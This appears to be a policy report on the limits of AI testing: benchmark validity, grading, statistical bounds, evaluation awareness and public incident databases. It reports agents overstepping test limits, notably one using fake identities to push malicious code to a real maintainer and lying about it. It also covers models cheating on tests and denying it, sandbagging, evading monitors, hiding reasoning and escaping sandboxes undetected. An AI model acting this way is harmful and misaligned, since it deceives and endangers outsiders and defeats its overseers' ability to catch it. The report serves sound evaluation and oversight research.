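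Problems with benchmarks are common. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. They split each benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, for instance, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of school word problems, and the metric is whether the final answer matches exactly. A benchmark can go wrong in any of these three parts. For example, some benchmarks reuse problems from an exam that bans calculators, so they use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model could do well on those problems and still fail with larger numbers.

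Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Most articles defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of these definitions were contested. This was often true of alignment benchmarks, which measured targets such as "harmlessness". Two developers could both report excellent harmlessness scores while using different definitions of harmlessness.

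Bean and colleagues also found that only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Suppose two models answer 100 questions each, and one gets 62 right and the other 59. Each score has a standard error of about five points, so the three-point difference could easily be chance, and an official could not reliably rank the models on it. The review covers articles published up to 2024, so it misses the newest tests, but some of the benchmarks from that period are still in use.

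### Errors in tests of agents

Agents are harder to evaluate than chatbots because a test needs a whole environment for them to act in. Caban, who works at the software company Red Hat, argues that errors enter at three stages and compound. The tasks may not represent the ability in question. The simulated customers or computer systems may not behave like real ones. The grader may also misjudge the result. Caban gives each stage a validity between 0 and 1 and proposes that

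V_total ≤ V₁ × V₂ × V₃

If the stages keep 70%, 80% and 75% of the valid signal, the whole test keeps at most 42%.

The evidence for the first two stages is fairly strong. Zhu and colleagues found flawed tasks in seven of the ten agent benchmarks they examined. Seshadri and colleagues, also cited by Caban, had language models play the customers in τ-bench's shop and compared the results with those from real people. The agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer.

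To assess the grading, Caban surveyed 55 papers on agent evaluation and looked for statistics on how well graders agree. Raw agreement is not enough. If two graders each pass 95% of answers at random, they will agree 90.5% of the time without reading any of them. Cohen's kappa, the best-known correction, is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures agreement between graders. It is 0 for two graders who score at random and 1 for perfect agreement. Gurram, whom Caban cites, found a kappa of 0.835 between two human graders. A grader that searched for matching text reached 0.049 against each human, and a single language model reached 0.567.

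Caban found that 26 of the 55 papers reported no statistic of this kind. About 80% of the papers reported none, chose one that did not fit the grading method, or reported one incompletely. Caban is rightly cautious about the 80% figure. The four raters, Caban and three language models, gave estimates from 61% to 84%, and Caban picked the papers to illustrate different failures. The language models also supported 8–10% of their judgements with quotations that do not appear in the papers.

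The figure of 26 is more reliable, since the raters mostly agreed on which statistic each paper had used. But it includes τ-bench and two other benchmarks for which omitting the statistic was not an oversight. A fixed rule grades all three, and Caban explains later in the paper that agreement between graders is meaningless for them because there is no second grader.

A fixed rule can still make the same mistake every time. Caban imagines a grader that checks whether an answer about the capital of France contains the word "Paris". It would accept an answer stating that Paris is not the capital. The grader is perfectly reliable, so repeating the test would not expose the mistake, and somebody has to read a sample of the answers to find it.

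The formula is less useful than the examples. Caban presents it as a heuristic and could not calculate V_total for any of the five benchmark set-ups in the paper. The three numbers also measure different kinds of things, so it is unclear what their product means. For τ-bench, Caban combines a flaw rate from the airline tasks with a simulation error from the shop tasks. A regulator should not set a legal minimum for V_total, but could ask a developer what evidence it has about the tasks, the simulation and the grading.

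### Which risks have tests

Apollo Research, a third-party evaluator, warned in *The Evals Gap* (November 2024) that the need for tests that can support rigorous safety claims could grow faster than the supply. It described existing tests as spot checks. It also estimated that running tests might be only a tenth of the total cost of evaluation, so paying for more test runs would not produce the missing tests.

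*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025), the best-known attempt to measure the gap, compared 194,955 benchmark questions with the model capabilities and propensities listed in the Code of Practice that accompanies the EU AI Act. Experts labelled a sample of 597 questions by hand. The team then chose the language model whose labels best matched theirs, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to label the rest.

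It found no questions that tested whether a model could evade human oversight, replicate or improve itself, or carry out AI research. Five questions tested autonomy, 17 tested knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, and 31 tested offensive hacking. More than 100,000 tested the tendency to hallucinate, or present false information as fact.

Caban overstates this study by citing it as showing zero coverage across the entire public benchmark corpus. Prandi and colleagues examined six benchmarks, mostly collections of exam-style questions that large developers cite in their public documents. Nobody would expect a multiple-choice exam to test whether a model can copy itself to another computer. Prandi and colleagues also left out SecureBio, which their own survey of developers lists as in use at OpenAI and Anthropic. They acknowledge that their selection is not exhaustive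 and that companies commission more specialised tests in private. The study does establish that a developer cannot demonstrate compliance with the EU's rules by citing its results on these six benchmarks.

The study may overstate coverage even of the risks that seem well covered. It counted factual exam questions as tests of hallucination. Most of the 813 questions on misalignment with human intent came from philosophy exams and tested knowledge of ethical theories, but a model that knows those theories can still deceive its user.

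Purpose-built tests have filled part of the gap. AISI's RepliBench, released in spring 2025 before Prandi and colleagues published, breaks self-replication into 20 evaluations, with tasks such as passing a financial company's identity checks and buying computing power. On 11 of these, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models had passed 60%. They were better at obtaining money and computing power than at copying themselves onto new machines and staying there. The tasks are simplified, and AISI cautions that success on them does not guarantee success in the real world. *SOCK* (2025), another self-replication benchmark, defines levels of replication and persistence for comparing models.

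*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) presents early results from Epoch AI's InnovationEval, in which a model tries to discover a machine learning technique that matches the improvement from a recent human-written paper it has never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of that improvement, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The results so far cover only one paper. A model could do badly on this test and still speed up research considerably by writing code and running experiments for human researchers.

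Evasion of oversight remains the least well covered of the three. AISI has tested for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. Models can sandbag when told to. AISI searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its past tests and found no model reasoning openly about sandbagging unprompted, though its monitors might have missed some cases. An agent could also evade oversight in other ways, such as disabling a monitor or hiding what it has done.

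Emmerson and colleagues have since assembled 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks into an index of the four systemic risks in the EU code, including loss of control. They acknowledge that coverage is still uneven. The index also illustrates how a single grade can mix different properties. Users can combine a model's safety score s with its general capability c, using a weight w between 0 and 1:

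score = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

In a hypothetical example, model A scores 80 for safety and 60 for capability, while model B scores 50 and 20. If the index ignores capability (w = 0), A leads by 80 to 50. With w at 0.5, B leads by 63 to 57 because its low capability limits the damage it could do. Both rankings are valid, so an official needs to know which one a developer is quoting. In a survey of 21 people who tried the index, 20 said they understood what the score represented, but only 10 said they understood what it did not represent.

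### Why a failure proves less than a success

A test can show that a model is able to complete a dangerous task, but not that it is unable to, because a model that fails might succeed with different instructions, better tools or a larger budget. Evaluators call the work of getting a model to show its full ability "elicitation".

Suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. Testers would bring it out 70% of the time if it existed, and would never see it if it did not. If they succeed, the official can be certain. If they fail, the probability that the model has the ability is still

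(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5) ≈ 23%

With testers who would find the ability 95% of the time, it would be about 5%. But nobody knows which kind of testers they have. Apollo Research pointed out that evaluators have no principled way to measure how hard they have tried. It also noted that users had jailbroken almost every recent model within hours or days of release, after developers' own testers had presumably found those models hard to break.

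A success is not always conclusive either. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI checked whether five leading models cheated on cybersecurity tasks. All five did, and most did not admit it when asked. A high score may therefore reflect skill at getting round the test, so testers need to read the transcripts before they treat a pass as proof of the skill the test is meant to measure.

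A model's score can depend heavily on its scaffold, the software around it that lets it use other programs or break a task into steps. In late 2024, the best scaffolds from outside developers raised the average success rate on SWE-bench, a set of software engineering problems, by almost 40% over the best model with a basic scaffold. The difference has since narrowed, though AISI is unsure why. If a developer tests a new model with a basic scaffold, customers may soon get better results from it than the developer did.

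The computing budget matters partly because it determines how often a model can try. A model that succeeds in 10% of independent attempts has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and a 99.5% chance in fifty. Testers who report the average will publish 10%, but the higher figures are more relevant to an attacker who can easily tell whether an exploit has worked. AISI concedes that it often cannot fine-tune the models it tests, does not give them the maximum computing power at run time, and does not always build special scaffolds, so its capability results are better read as minimums.

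Wording and context also affect how a model behaves. Emmerson and colleagues rephrased their test items in several ways and placed them in simulated work settings with added pressure. When they counted only the worst response to each item, models' safety scores fell by 14 to 37 points. Some of this drop is an artefact, because the lowest of several noisy scores will usually be below their average even if the wording makes no difference. A human checker also judged that only 83% of a sample of the altered items still tested the original harm. The worst case is still the better guide to misuse, since an attacker can keep rephrasing a request until something works. The average is more useful for predicting what happens with ordinary users, who mostly ask once.

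### What a clean result leaves open

Developers sometimes report that a model did nothing wrong in a large number of trials. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 in the rule of three comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%. If people then use the model 10 million times, the result is compatible with anywhere from zero to 30,000 failures. To bring the upper limit down to 30 failures, testers would need a million trials without a failure.

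Small tests can miss even frequent failures. In July 2026, AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. The rate was about 8%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 15% if the runs are treated as independent and equally likely to fail. In its trends report, AISI usually ran each task ten times. At a rate of 8%, a team that ran this challenge ten times would have had a 43% chance of seeing no such action, and it would have needed about 35 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

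The 3/n rule assumes that the trials are independent and that the grader catches every failure, and a developer should have to defend both assumptions. If the 1,000 trials consist of 50 prompts repeated 20 times each, and the prompt largely determines whether the model fails, the developer has closer to 50 independent trials, and the bound is about 6%. If the trials are independent but the grader catches only half of the failures, the bound doubles from 0.3% to 0.6%, or 60,000 failures in 10 million uses.

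Above all, a test's trials must resemble real use, including its mix of users, tasks and tools. A thousand polite questions in English reveal little about how a model handles long sessions with access to a company's files. Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test, and running more trials does not fix this.

Attackers also break the assumption, because they choose requests to make the model fail. Even if this gave them no advantage, a low failure rate would offer limited protection. An attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts against safeguards that fail 0.3% of the time has a 95% chance of getting through at least once. A regulator would also need to know how many attempts a user can make before the developer notices and closes the account.

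## Whether behaviour in a test predicts behaviour in use

External validity is the degree to which a test result holds outside the test. A driving test has it if people who pass go on to drive safely with no examiner in the car. An AI test can measure what its makers intended and still lack external validity if it is run under conditions that don't occur in real use.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between how a system performs in tests before release and how useful or dangerous it is in practice. It also warns that models have become more likely to tell tests apart from real use, so dangerous abilities may go unnoticed until after release.

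The gap between behaviour in tests and in use matters most for propensity evaluations. A model that writes a working exploit in a test can presumably write one elsewhere. But if it leaves a stranger's computer alone during the test, the model may have had no reason to touch it. UK AISI considers it much harder to find out whether models will misbehave when they get the chance than to find out what they can do.

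### Differences between the tested model and the product

When AISI tests a model with the developer's classifiers switched off, the difference between the tested model and the product depends on the customer. After one such test of Claude Mythos 5, AISI said the conditions did not reflect how models reach the public. But iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* points out that Anthropic offers Mythos 5 to invited organisations without the classifiers built into Fable 5, so the test was closer to real use for those organisations.

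The tools around a model can also change a result. Expert teams who tried Claude Mythos 5.2 on biology tasks reported significant operational problems. According to the system card (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*), some of these problems may have come from the product and its tools rather than the model's abilities. If so, a better interface could raise the model's performance, as a better scaffold can.

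Developers also replace models quickly. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, Mythos 5.1 in September and Mythos 5.2 in November. It also changed the safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September models says that Fable 5.1 lets all customers look for vulnerabilities in source code. Jones reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (2026) that this was the first time Anthropic had released a model without first submitting it to AISI. An official who used AISI's pre-release results that month would have been relying on tests of an older model, which AISI later found behaved very differently from Mythos 5.1.

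### The July 2026 test

In July 2026 AISI ran seven models on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks, to compare a new range with an existing one. It did 122 runs in all and told each agent to find a protected piece of data. It switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools. It did not tell them to leave outsiders alone, because it had not thought this necessary for models with alignment training, which is meant to make a model act as its developers intend.

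The task was hard, and in some runs the instructions mistakenly forbade the intended route to the solution. Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route in seven of the ten runs with these instructions, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The mistake does not fully explain this behaviour, since agents also overstepped in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the task as intended.

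In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried permitted methods first and failed. It then concluded that the target network obtained software from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and chose a project whose developer had no connection to the test. It submitted malicious code to the project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. When an outsider warned publicly that the code was malicious, Mythos 5 passed the code off as an innocent mistake and tried to add it again, but the maintainer never accepted it.

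AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped all the runs within about an hour. The institute found no resulting harm but said only human vigilance had prevented the agents from succeeding in several cases.

AISI counted 19 actions outside the limits of the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one run. One agent left public messages inviting other agents to cooperate, and later agents found and reused accounts it had set up. The runs were therefore not independent, so the 4% to 15% confidence interval calculated earlier for this test is probably too narrow.

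Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examined the same records. Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). Anthropic judged the case about as serious as an earlier one, in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library during another test. In the eight other runs Anthropic reviewed, the model often tried to guess the evaluation computer's password or to manipulate AI tools that it expected to review its code.

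### Replaying the attack

Mythos 5 had called the people it was targeting "personas". If it sincerely took them for characters in the exercise, the incident would be weak evidence of how it treats people it believes are real. AISI researchers tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026).

Agents on long tasks periodically summarise their work and continue from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and removed misleading words such as "persona". They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test, and let the model continue. Another AI system simulated a realistic response to each action, so nothing reached the internet. Separately, they asked the model whether continuing would harm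 a real person. They ran each model 25 times at each of nine levels of added information.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. It continued the attack anyway, and with all 16 additions it did so in all 25 runs. The researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing it. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model continued in only 3 of 25 runs. That is still a poor result for a direct order, although an operator would normally put such an order in the main instructions, not in a summary.

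Other models behaved as Mythos 5 did. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that attacking would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, a more recent Anthropic model, did not attack. The result depends partly on what the models were asked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear mismatch between answers and actions in three models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5).

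In the middle of long tasks, Mythos 5 often acted against what it could identify as the right answer. It could still get an excellent score on a benchmark of ethical questions, so regulators have good reason to distrust tests of a model's stated opinions.

The model's arguments that the maintainer was fictional were often bad. In 90% of its answers, it pointed to a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have one too. In 12%, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was fake. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which favoured the conclusion that let the model continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that it arose because training rewarded the model for completing tasks. Their evidence for this cause is indirect, since they had no detailed information about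 the training.

### A wider set of scenarios

To find out whether the July attack was a one-off, the same researchers built 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges, each beginning with a summary of failed attempts. They ran each challenge two to five times per model and counted how often the model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise. When a model did not try, they examined why it stopped.

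| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave for not doing so in other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
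| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5's is less reassuring. GPT-5.5 mostly refrained from attacking because an attack looked impractical, so it might attack if it had a better opportunity or if an update made it more capable.

These percentages do not estimate how often a model would attack someone in ordinary use. Mythos 5 overstepped in 21% of its July runs and tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of the new ones, presumably mainly because every new scenario started from failure. A request for help with a spreadsheet does not put a model under similar pressure, but customers also give agents long and frustrating tasks, and the scenarios are a reasonable warning about those.

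### How testers measure evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is probably in a test. It can distort a result in either direction. A model may behave worse than it would in real use if it thinks its surroundings are simulated and so expects nobody to get hurt, or better if it thinks somebody is testing its alignment.

In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its 32% attack rate may overstate how often it would attack on the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that the attacks were still outside its instructions.

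In the reasoning it wrote while working, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs. When testers asked it afterwards what the task was for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time. The rate at which it recognised a test during the task could lie between these figures or outside them. A model may recognise a test without writing this down, but asking about the task's purpose may also prompt it to work out something it had not considered.

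As models improve, their stated suspicion of being tested is likely to become a worse measure of whether they recognise a test. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that several properties that let monitors catch an AI agent are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. According to a news account of the work, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing out any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. A model that can do this can also conclude silently that it is in a test. The news account also reports that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, and that OpenAI found its agents wrote noticeably less when they knew a monitor was reading.

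A third method uses interpretability tools to infer what a model represents internally as it works. This can detect signs that the model suspects a test even when its output doesn't mention it, but the results need interpretation, and few people outside the developer have the access to check them.

### What suspicion does to a good result

Let s be the proportion of test runs in which the model suspects a test. The failure rate that testers observe is

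r(test) = s × r(suspecting) + (1 − s) × r(unsuspecting)

If the model seldom suspects in real use that it is being tested, its failure rate there will be closer to its rate when it does not suspect a test, even if the tasks are the same as in the evaluation.

Opus 5.5 made no attempt to deliver malicious code in 300 runs. If the runs are independent, the 3/n rule puts its failure rate in such scenarios below about 1%. But suppose it had suspected a test in 96% of the runs. Only 12 runs would then show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, and the upper bound on its failure rate in that case would be 22%. If it had also suspected a test in some of those 12 without saying so, the bound would be higher.

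A model's suspicion that it is being tested affects a result only if it changes the model's behaviour, so testers need to measure the size of that change as well as how common suspicion is. They can start by comparing runs with and without suspicion, but the least realistic scenarios probably raise the most suspicion and may differ in other ways too. A better experiment would keep the task the same and vary only the clues that it is a test.

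XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better alignment training may have contributed to the newer Claude models' improvement. AISI says it cannot confidently credit training, because the newer models also suspected much more often that their alignment was being tested. Both explanations could be partly right, but AISI's caution seems justified until somebody shows that the newer models also behave well when they don't suspect a test.

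### The results for Claude Mythos 5.2

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, December 2026) reports that, in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The figure counts every case in which the model considered the possibility, whether or not it was convinced.

Anthropic's own figure of 43% measures something narrower. An AI investigator used interpretability tools to examine transcripts from an automated audit of the model's behaviour, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. The figure is the share of transcripts that scored 6 or more, meaning that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a concrete choice. The share was 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, posted on the forum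 LessWrong, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little indication of whether suspicion made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The objection is fair, and a regulator would most want to know the direction and size of that effect.

AISI also tested whether the model could break out of a sandbox, the sealed environment in which an agent works. According to 凤凰网科技, the sandboxes were simulated, and a monitor checked the models' actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of runs. When it tried, it escaped without setting off an alarm 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It therefore escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. AISI had switched off the safeguards and told the model to try, so the 45% mostly measures ability and is weak evidence of how often Mythos 5.2 would try to escape unprompted.

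Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour by its models as low. It raised the rating from "very low" in August 2026 because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the report for METR without access to further evidence.

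### From good behaviour in tests to good behaviour in use

Developers want to argue that a model that behaved well in tests will also behave well in use. This argument can be strengthened, but it depends on several premises that a regulator should examine separately.

Using tests to predict behaviour in use assumes, among other things, that the tests included the situations that matter. Even AISI's experienced testers did not expect an agent to deceive a software maintainer to finish an exercise. The best remedy is to make tests more realistic, with long tasks, ordinary tools and some goals that the agent cannot reach by permitted means. But realism can also make tests more dangerous, as when open internet access allowed the July agents to reach real people. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests afterwards, and by October it had tightened internet access and introduced live monitoring, as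 it explains in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). These precautions were clearly necessary, but a model may also find it easier to recognise a more restricted environment as a test.

The argument also assumes that people will use the same system the testers examined. A regulator can deal with this fairly easily by requiring each result to state the model version, safeguards and tools, and by requiring new tests after a significant change. The difficulty would be deciding which changes are significant, given that there were three versions of Mythos in about five months.

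It is harder to defend the premise that the model behaved well for reasons that will still apply in use, because it may have suspected a test or, like GPT-5.5, seen no practical way to misbehave. Replaying real traffic helps because it should contain fewer signs of a test. Testers give the new model records of work that people gave to an earlier model and observe what the new one does next. OpenAI has used a method of this kind on its internal coding traffic to forecast misbehaviour.

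Replay also has limits. Once the new model does something the old one did not, the record no longer contains the response to that action, so testers have to simulate it. Old traffic also omits tasks people will attempt only with a better model, and companies may be unable to share it with outsiders for privacy reasons.

Models sometimes suspect that they are in a simulation even when they are doing real work. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76% for how often this happened in its internal traffic. A test can also reach real systems by mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Their instructions said that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Other companies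 have reported related cases, including one in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misbehaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's output describes the situation as simulated. This is good advice for judging whether a model can misbehave in this way. It is less helpful for estimating how often it would do so in use, because some models probably do take more risks when they correctly identify a situation as simulated.

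Developers also have to assume that they noticed any misbehaviour. Anthropic's first search for such incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a set in which models also had internet access. Its second search covered roughly 481 million, of which Claude reviewed the 9.2 million flagged by an initial scan. The second search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. It is much better evidence, but an AI reviewer can accept a faulty justification. Anthropic's routine monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour in one of the four cases, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look legitimate. Reviewers should compare an agent's actions with its instructions before reading its explanation.

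Finally, a good test record supports a release only if failures too rare to appear in tests would be tolerable in use. Monitoring after release is the main remedy because it covers real tasks at a scale no test can match. *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes an example. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview, an earlier model, a 24-hour alignment review before staff could use it widely as an agent, but the most concerning behaviour emerged only later, in monitored internal use. The institute concludes that control should depend less on tests before release and more on gradual release, live monitoring and repeated authorisation.

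That conclusion is persuasive for failures that a developer can detect and reverse, but less so for harm that is irreversible or that nobody notices for months. One of Anthropic's four incidents happened in January 2026, and the company did not find it until August.

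## What public incident databases can show

Anthropic found its four cases of unauthorised access by searching its own transcripts. Outsiders cannot search those transcripts, so they learn how AI fails in use mainly from public incident databases.

### Three definitions and one scam

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus on what counts as an AI incident as of July 2025. The main collections still use different definitions, which Sidhu and colleagues compare:

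- For the AI Incident Database, somebody must allege that an AI system was implicated in harm or near harm to people, property or the environment.
- For the OECD, the development, use or malfunction of an AI system must lead to actual harm, directly or indirectly. Violations of rights and disruption of critical infrastructure count as harm.
- For AIAAIC, a sudden event must become public, take the form of a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis, and cause harm or potentially cause it.

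Sean McGregor, founder of the AI Incident Database, explained the choice of the word "incident" at a NIST workshop in May 2026. According to his slides, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026), words such as "accident" and "failure" do not cover intended harm. Those terms would exclude an attempted romance scam on an elderly man in Miaoli, because the fraudster's image generator worked as designed.

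The table applies the three written definitions to that scam and to two variations on it.

| What happens | AI Incident Database | OECD | AIAAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man pays | Incident | Incident | Incident |
| Bank staff and police stop the payment (the real case) | Incident, as near harm | Hazard | Incident |
| Police warn that such a scam could happen | Issue | Hazard | Issue |

Two databases use the term "issue", both for something short of an incident. In the AI Incident Database, an issue is an alleged harm that has yet to occur or be detected. In AIAAIC, it is public concern about a system without evidence of an incident or recognised harm, according to *When Artificial Intelligence Fails* (Rodrigues, Resseguier and Santiago, 2023).

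In practice, the OECD's monitor counted the real case as an incident, although the harm had been averted according to the monitor's own machine-written explanation. An official therefore needs to check both a collection's definition and how the collection applies it. Laws use narrower categories, such as the EU's "serious incident", and a database entry does not establish that an event falls into one.

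### One fault, thousands of victims

In July 2026, Discord's automated moderation system reportedly banned more than 8,000 users over harmless images. The AI Incident Database records these bans in a single entry, according to *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), which covers entries added from May to July that year. The roundup also lists at least 15 entries about AI-generated or manipulated media in Kosovo, some of which concern a single image or video.

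The OECD's monitor is no more consistent. In early December 2026, it had one entry for a South Korean pupil who used AI and a hidden camera to cheat in exams, and one for AI-enabled fraud throughout Brazil, with estimated losses of up to 57.8 billion reais a year. A fall in the price of Bitcoin, caused partly by investors' fears about AI and encryption, appeared twice under different headlines.

*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2025), by Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, reviews more than 750 incidents for cases that were hard to record. One difficulty it describes is that a popular chatbot can fail thousands of people in much the same way even if the probability of failure is small. The paper proposes recording "variants", which are further cases that have the same system and causes as a known incident and result in similar harm. Editors could then keep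 one entry for a fault and still count how often it recurred.

To use variants properly, editors need to know what caused each case, which they often don't. Reports of crashes involving the same car model may lack the technical details needed to distinguish one fault from another.

The start or end of an incident can also be unclear. Dutch authorities wrongly accused families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Paeth and colleagues could not tell when the faulty components came into use. The harm has no clear end date either, since many of the children went into foster care. The database treats the scandal as one incident, although each family could reasonably count as a separate one.

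Some harms have no identifiable victim. YouTube's recommendation system allegedly showed more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the result of the 2020 US election. No single viewer was clearly harmed, but many people would consider the overall effect harmful to society. The editors include cases like this but admit they are the hardest to compare with others.

The best way to count incidents depends on what the count is for. A developer fixing Discord's moderation system needs one record of the fault, while an official deciding whether to intervene needs to know that it affected 8,000 people. Databases could meet both needs by recording each fault once, with an estimate of how many people it harmed and a note on how reliable the estimate is. Until they do, incident totals will combine cases as small as a single image with cases as large as a nationwide crime wave.

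### How an event becomes a record

An Australian patient agreed to let AI software transcribe her appointment with a urologist. The software reportedly added to her medical record a false claim that she used psychedelic mushrooms. The broadcaster ABC covered the case in August 2026, and in September it became Incident 1695 in the AI Incident Database.

That entry exists only because somebody noticed the mistake. An automated monitor would probably have missed it, because a false sentence in a medical record can look just like a true one. Monitors miss many problems even in cloud services, where operators watch their own systems. A 2025 study by Yan and colleagues, cited by Sidhu and colleagues, found that people, not automated monitors, had reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI cloud services. Some harms are invisible to the company that runs the system, and only the people affected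 can report them. Near misses are even easier to overlook. Mature high-risk industries systematically collect reports of them, but nobody has built a widely used system for doing so in AI.

A mistake has to become public before a public database can record it. Companies have the best information about failures, but fear of lawsuits discourages them from sharing it, according to *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026). Many companies collect complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes as incident reports without using the word "harm", but these seldom reach a public database.

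The databases then take different routes from the news story to the record:

- Anyone can submit a story to the AI Incident Database, even anonymously. Its editors decide whether the event qualifies and whether it belongs with an existing incident. They usually write "reportedly" or "allegedly" in the title.
- AIAAIC's contributors find cases through news alerts, newsletters and public submissions. They assess, classify and summarise each one, and the managing editor approves it before publication. High-quality mainstream media must have covered the event, so a story that only the technical press reported does not qualify.
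- In 2024, the OECD's automated monitor took each headline and summary from the outlet with the most web traffic, according to Ledford's *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?* (2025). A popular newspaper's mistake could therefore become the official-looking version of the event.

The delay between an incident and its addition to a database varies greatly. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a mean delay of 170 days for self-driving car incidents in the AI Incident Database. For deepfakes (realistic AI-generated imitations of people), the median delay since 2021 was one day. Because a few very late additions can raise a mean considerably, typical delays for the two groups probably differ less than these figures suggest.

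A company that disagrees with a database entry may have trouble getting it changed. Rodrigues and colleagues examined four databases and found that none set out a detailed process for contesting an entry, although AIAAIC accepted complaints by email. A regulator who wants to rely on an entry should therefore ask the company for its account first.

### Who edits and who pays

| Collection | Latest available total | Who edits it | Who pays |
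|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Entry numbers up to at least 1836 (November 2026) | Two incident editors | Grants, donations and a research institute |
| OECD monitor | About 19,660 incidents and hazards (December 2026) | Mostly software | The OECD |
| AIAAIC Repository | Almost 1,200 entries (November 2023) | A managing editor and contributors | Private funders |

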